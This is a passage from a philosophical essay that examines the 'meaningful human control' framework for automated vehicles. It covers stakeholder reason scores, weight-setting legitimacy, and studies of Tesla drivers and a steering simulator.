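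The first premise comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths these weapons cause, although the ethics of war requires that somebody can be. Veluwenkamp distinguishes whether anyone is responsible from whether we can find out who is. A weapon that always chose the option with the fewest casualties might behave well. But if it killed someone unjustly, we could not tell from this principle who should answer for the death.

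He bases the second premise on what the framework's supporters have written. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want to identify whose reasons a system tracks because this helps to determine who controls it. Calvert and colleagues hold drivers fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions.

The third premise is easiest to see if utilitarianism is true. Any reason for the car to stay behind the cyclist then counts equally for the driver, the designer and the policymaker. No set of reasons belongs to the driver alone, so showing that the car responds to those reasons cannot single him out. A utilitarian could object that people still have different things to do, since the driver can brake and the policymaker can have the line repainted. But the tracking condition still cannot single out the driver, because it concerns what the car does, and they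 all have the same reasons about that.

A theory that allows some agent-relative reasons avoids the contradiction, but not the whole difficulty. The cyclist's safety is the most important reason in her case, and on most theories it is a reason for everybody. The Delft models attach it to "the cyclist", the person who benefits, although mainly the driver and the designers have to act on it. Suppose a designer gives her nearly all the weight, so that the car does whatever she would want. If tracking alone determined responsibility, she would be largely responsible for the conduct of a car she had never seen. A defender would answer that she fails the tracing condition, because she doesn't know what the car can do and has no role in running it. This is a good answer, but it relies on tracing to determine whether she is responsible.

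Veluwenkamp offers supporters of the framework three options. They can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit an engineering method to one side of a long dispute in ethics. They can return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone. That is compatible with any moral theory, but they would lose the support of the theories of responsibility and have to find other support. Or they can drop the second premise. Tracking would then require only that a system respond to the relevant facts and normative reasons, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible.

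He considers the last option the most plausible, and the cyclist example supports him. Adopting it would change the purpose of the Delft models. A score would no longer need to belong to anyone, although stakeholders would still be the obvious people to ask whether it was right. This option would not resolve Kozlovski's later objection that normative reasons can leave a choice open.

The ambiguity persists in later work. Suryana cites Veluwenkamp for the view that reasons are considerations that justify how a system ought to behave. He then replaces "reasons" with "expectations" and studies what drivers expect. But a passenger can expect a car to brake late because he has seen it do so, without thinking that it should. In a proposition defended with his dissertation, Suryana also calls for quantifying "the reasons underlying their actions", which are motivating reasons.

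### What the scores measure

A number can represent a reason for an action without being one, much as a thermometer reading can represent a fever that needs treatment. It represents the reason well if it changes when the justification changes and otherwise stays the same.

The driver's score fails in both respects. It represents impatience, which is a feeling, and indirectly the wish to arrive soon. A surgeon late for an emergency operation might sit calmly behind the cyclist, while a tourist with nothing to do might be unable to bear following anyone. Suryana suggests learning the thresholds from human data. If engineers set them to match each person's patience, the tourist's car would overtake first. To represent a justification, the score would need to include how much time overtaking saves, what harm the delay does and whom it affects. It would also need a condition for when delay is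 an acceptable reason to cross a line at all.

The comfort part of the cyclist's score also measures a feeling, but the feeling is part of what matters. Being followed closely is unpleasant for her, which counts against doing it even if the car is under perfect control. A utilitarian would say the same of the driver's annoyance, though only in proportion to how unpleasant it is. The safety part is less satisfactory because its threshold is the distance a cyclist perceives as safe. A cyclist wearing headphones may feel safe with a car a metre behind her, but that doesn't lower her risk. The model would need a separate estimate of the actual risk, like the one in the Munich planner.

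The policymaker's score treats the law as one party's satisfaction, but overtaking across the double line is illegal however much or little the policymaker cares about it. The formula uses only the position of the car, so the score measures compliance and is mislabelled as satisfaction. To represent a legal reason, the formula would need information about whether the rule applies on this road, what exceptions it has and whether the person who made it had the authority. To represent the reason behind the law, it would need information about the danger.

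Weights inferred from recorded driving represent wishes at best. The risks in the Munich planner and the collision rules in a rulebook are closer to normative reasons, since the chance of injuring someone counts against a manoeuvre whether or not anybody is upset about it. They fit Veluwenkamp's preferred option well because they don't have to belong to anyone. They still don't fully justify a manoeuvre, because someone has to argue for how much a given risk should count, and the formula doesn't contain that argument.

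### Selecting for the proxy

Even a score that is a good proxy for a reason can stop representing that reason once software optimises the score. Suryana proposes, as future work, searching for trajectories that maximise the scores of all stakeholders. The more trajectories a planner can search, the more likely it is to find one that scores well only because of an error in the score.

Suppose all candidate trajectories are equally good for the cyclist, but each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the planner selects the trajectory with the highest score, that score is too high by 0.10 on average with four candidates, as in the Delft study, by 0.25 with 100, and by almost 0.39 with 10,000. A researcher who checked a random sample of trajectories would find the scores correct on average, because only the selected trajectories are systematically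 overrated.

The errors in the Delft formulas are systematic, which makes them easier to exploit. The formulas give a car that follows 13 m behind the cyclist the maximum score for everyone involved, however late its passenger is, and a planner that compares enough candidate trajectories would find this one. A human driver may also use distance as a rule of thumb for a cyclist's comfort. But if the cyclist keeps looking over her shoulder at 13 m, the driver can see that the rule has failed and drop back, because the driver's concern is the cyclist's comfort. The planner's formula contains only the distance, so her discomfort would not change the score. Engineers could reduce the problem by asking cyclists about the trajectories that the planner actually selects.

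### Breaking a rule by a little

A car can break a rule by more or less, and a rule can be more or less binding. A rulebook can measure how far a car crosses a line and still treat every crossing as a violation. The policymaker's score instead gives 0.90 to a car half a metre over the line, as though it had mostly complied. Crossing by less is better, but it still breaks the rule, just as someone who repays 90 of the 100 euros they owe is still in debt.

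The score also returns to 1 once the car is back in its lane, but a driver who crossed the same line has committed an offence and may have to justify it in court months later.

Suryana compares the overtake to mounting a kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass, which is technically illegal but which many people regard as serving the common good. If another driver mounted the same kerb by the same distance to get round a queue, a score for rule-breaking based on the car's position would be the same for both. A weighted sum could distinguish them only by how much each manoeuvre gains, so a long enough queue would justify mounting the kerb as much as an ambulance does. Most people who accept the first manoeuvre would reject the second however long the queue was. If the rule is an exclusionary reason, the sum should not include the driver's delay.

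An engineer could keep the gradual score for choosing between violations and add a separate record of whether the car broke the law. The record should not reset when the car returns to its lane, and it should include the consideration that was supposed to justify the violation. Someone would have to decide beforehand which considerations can justify a violation.

### Who may set the weights

Even if somebody discovered the correct weights, that would not by itself give them the right to put those weights into the car. The passenger can accept being late, and the cyclist can accept being followed, but neither can accept a risk on behalf of a motorcyclist who might come round the bend. The manufacturer is hardly neutral either, because the passenger is its customer and the cyclist is not.

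Suryana leaves the weights open and calls for research on how to derive them empirically. A survey could show which weights people prefer, which would help whoever has to decide, but it would not give a manufacturer the right to impose them. Setting the weights equal would also be a choice.

An official with the authority to weigh drivers' time against the danger of overtaking already did so when deciding to put a double line on this road. A model that gives the policymaker and the driver a third of the weight each weighs the same delay again and treats the official's decision as only one of three inputs. The official may have decided badly, or may not have considered cyclists riding at 5 km/h, and either would be a reason to change the rule. Manufacturers can argue for that change to the road authority, but it isn't obvious that they may make it themselves in software.

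### What the modellers can reply

The modellers say that they expose conflicts and do not endorse illegal overtaking. This is fair for the alignment study, where Suryana uses the selection only for evaluation and comparison. But his dissertation also describes using the method in a vehicle, where the planner would pass the highest-scoring trajectory on for execution. He writes that this evaluation layer "ensures Meaningful Human Control over the trajectory-selection stage". The score would then determine what the car does as well as describe a conflict. If the car crosses the line because of that score, somebody has in effect approved the crossing.

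They also argue that explicit weights can be inspected. A regulator approving a new vehicle could see that a trajectory scores lower on compliance and higher on comfort, and could ask the manufacturer to justify the trade-off. This is an advantage over a planner whose trade-offs nobody can find. Inspection doesn't make a weight legitimate, because an inspector who reads "0.33" learns what the manufacturer chose but not why. Still, people can object only to choices they know about, so publishing the weights may well be a necessary step towards legitimate ones.

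Another possible defence is that human judgement is no more transparent. Suryana notes that drivers usually make these choices intuitively, and their later explanations may be rationalisations. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects formulas because they are imperfect, but it is limited. Society relies on drivers being present, licensed and liable, and on their ability to notice something no rule mentions and to change their minds when someone objects, rather than on their transparency. A formula is easier to inspect than a driver, but it still needs people who can do these things and are willing to answer for it.

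### What Tesla drivers reported

Researchers could also ask people whether automated vehicles respond to their reasons. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) did this in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, using the 99 usable interviews from an existing set of 103 with Tesla drivers. The interviewers had recruited the drivers through social media, and Tesla had chosen who could use the test software partly by safety score, so the sample probably leans towards careful enthusiasts.

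The interviews contained no questions about tracking. The researchers searched the transcripts for passages in which words for a driving task, such as "brake", occurred close to words such as "safe" or "trust". They then judged for each passage whether the car had done what the driver wanted, and whether he felt safe or trusted it. Added up over accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane, the results were:

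| What the driver expressed | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never reported feeling unsafe when the car was doing what they wanted. This is less informative than it looks, because the researchers usually had only the driver's own words from which to judge both things. If a driver complained that the car braked at the wrong moment and frightened him, they could code that one remark both as feeling unsafe and as the car not doing what he wanted.

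In 13 passages, drivers felt safe although the car had not tracked their reasons. Some felt safe because they could easily take over, like the driver who kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. One driver described how the car changed into a lane that did not look faster but was faster ten seconds later. Suryana and colleagues count this as a failure to track because he had not expected the car to do it. But he presumably wanted the faster lane, and by Veluwenkamp's standard the car responded to the normative reason, which was that the lane was faster, even though he had not seen this. Another driver liked that the car kept its indicator on for the whole lane change, whereas people often let it blink only a couple of times. Suryana and colleagues also count this as a failure, though it is probably the better way to signal.

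Suryana's sixth chapter analyses the same interviews again, this time covering tracing as well. Suryana judges tracking by whether four safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, worked as Tesla describes them and whether drivers felt safe. Tracing is judged against Tesla's instructions that drivers stay alert with both hands on the wheel, be ready to correct the car and accept responsibility for it. Suryana concludes that the systems do not fully satisfy either condition. The safety features sometimes failed in bad weather or on poor roads. Drivers knew that they were formally responsible, but as they came to trust the car they grew complacent and did not consistently follow the instructions.

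The finding about complacency is important because it shows that a manufacturer can't create meaningful human control just by telling drivers they are in charge. The criteria are weaker because they rely on the manufacturer's own standards, using its specification for the car and its instructions for the driver. Tesla's rolling stop would have met the first standard, since the car did what the company had designed it to do. And a driver who accepts responsibility because the instructions require it may have accepted more than is fair.

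### Feeling understood, and feeling responsible

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment for this purpose in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 from the university community in Delft used a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Each drove a stretch of two-way road nine times, once unaided and eight times with automated steering. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and had to overtake nine slower vehicles with oncoming traffic. In four runs, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel continuously (haptic shared control). In the other four, the automation gave way when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough and took over again when the driver stopped doing so (traded control).

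In every automated run, the car steered without warning towards a motorcyclist, as if it had failed to detect him, and would have hit him if the driver had done nothing. After each run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including "I felt that the automated vehicle understood my intentions" and "I felt responsible for the driving task".

The researchers predicted 15 links between how people drove and how they answered, and the data confirmed one. Drivers felt less understood by the car the more they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. This result would survive a correction for testing 15 hypotheses. People who reacted more slowly to the failure also reported having more control, which was statistically significant but the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. That result would not survive the correction, but it is a reason to be wary of using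 reported control as a measure of actual control.

Even the confirmed link has a limitation, as George and colleagues point out. The car followed a prerecorded path with settings that did not adapt to the driver, so it had no understanding of anyone's intentions. They conclude that designers may be able to make people feel understood by carefully tuning the steering, without the car responding to their intentions. A manufacturer that used such ratings to measure tracking could therefore get good results without any tracking.

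Participants rated their responsibility highly in both kinds of automated run. The ratings showed no link to how often drivers took over or how far they moved the car from its planned path, the two measures the researchers expected to matter. George and colleagues suggest that people felt responsible because the instructions had told them they were, even where the system limited what they could do. In their written comments, some participants said they felt less responsible when the wheel forced them into a movement, and others when they had nothing to do. Participants also wrote that dangerous moments and distrust of the car made them feel more responsible. In another of the propositions that accompany his dissertation, Suryana claims that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. A car could achieve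 this by driving badly, so feeling responsible can't be the right goal for designers.

Suryana concludes from this study that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The experiment supports this only modestly, since 24 participants may be too few to detect a weak link, and the ratings measured drivers' awareness of their responsibility, not whether anyone could trace it to them. The stronger, conceptual argument is that tracing depends partly on what a person understands. Two drivers can grip the wheel in the same way and swerve at the same moment, even if one understands the car's limits and the other believes it never makes mistakes. Asking them a few questions might reveal this difference, which a recording of their steering would not.

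### Treated justifiably

Feelings are still useful as evidence. The 37 passages in which Tesla drivers felt unsafe point to behaviour that engineers should examine, and for comfort a person's own report is about the best evidence available. But whether a driver is satisfied doesn't settle whether the car acted justifiably. The car is justified in refusing to tailgate a cyclist even if its driver wants it to. If it squeezed past the cyclist within its own lane, a driver in a hurry might well rate it highly for understanding his intentions, even though it had wronged the cyclist.

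Both research projects asked only the people inside the car. George and colleagues did not have to consider how the motorcyclist felt about a car steering towards him, because he was simulated. Real cars share the road with people who never agreed to the software and can't take over when it fails, so a justification has to be one that could be offered to them as well. The cyclist could reasonably ask what the car gained by passing her so closely, and telling her that the driver felt the car understood him would not answer her question.

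People's expectations also change. One Tesla driver said he took over whenever he felt unsafe, but that "the more I drive it, the more comfortable I get". He may have learned what the car does well, or he may have got used to its faults. If tracking means meeting expectations, a manufacturer can improve its score by changing the car or by waiting for drivers to get used to it.
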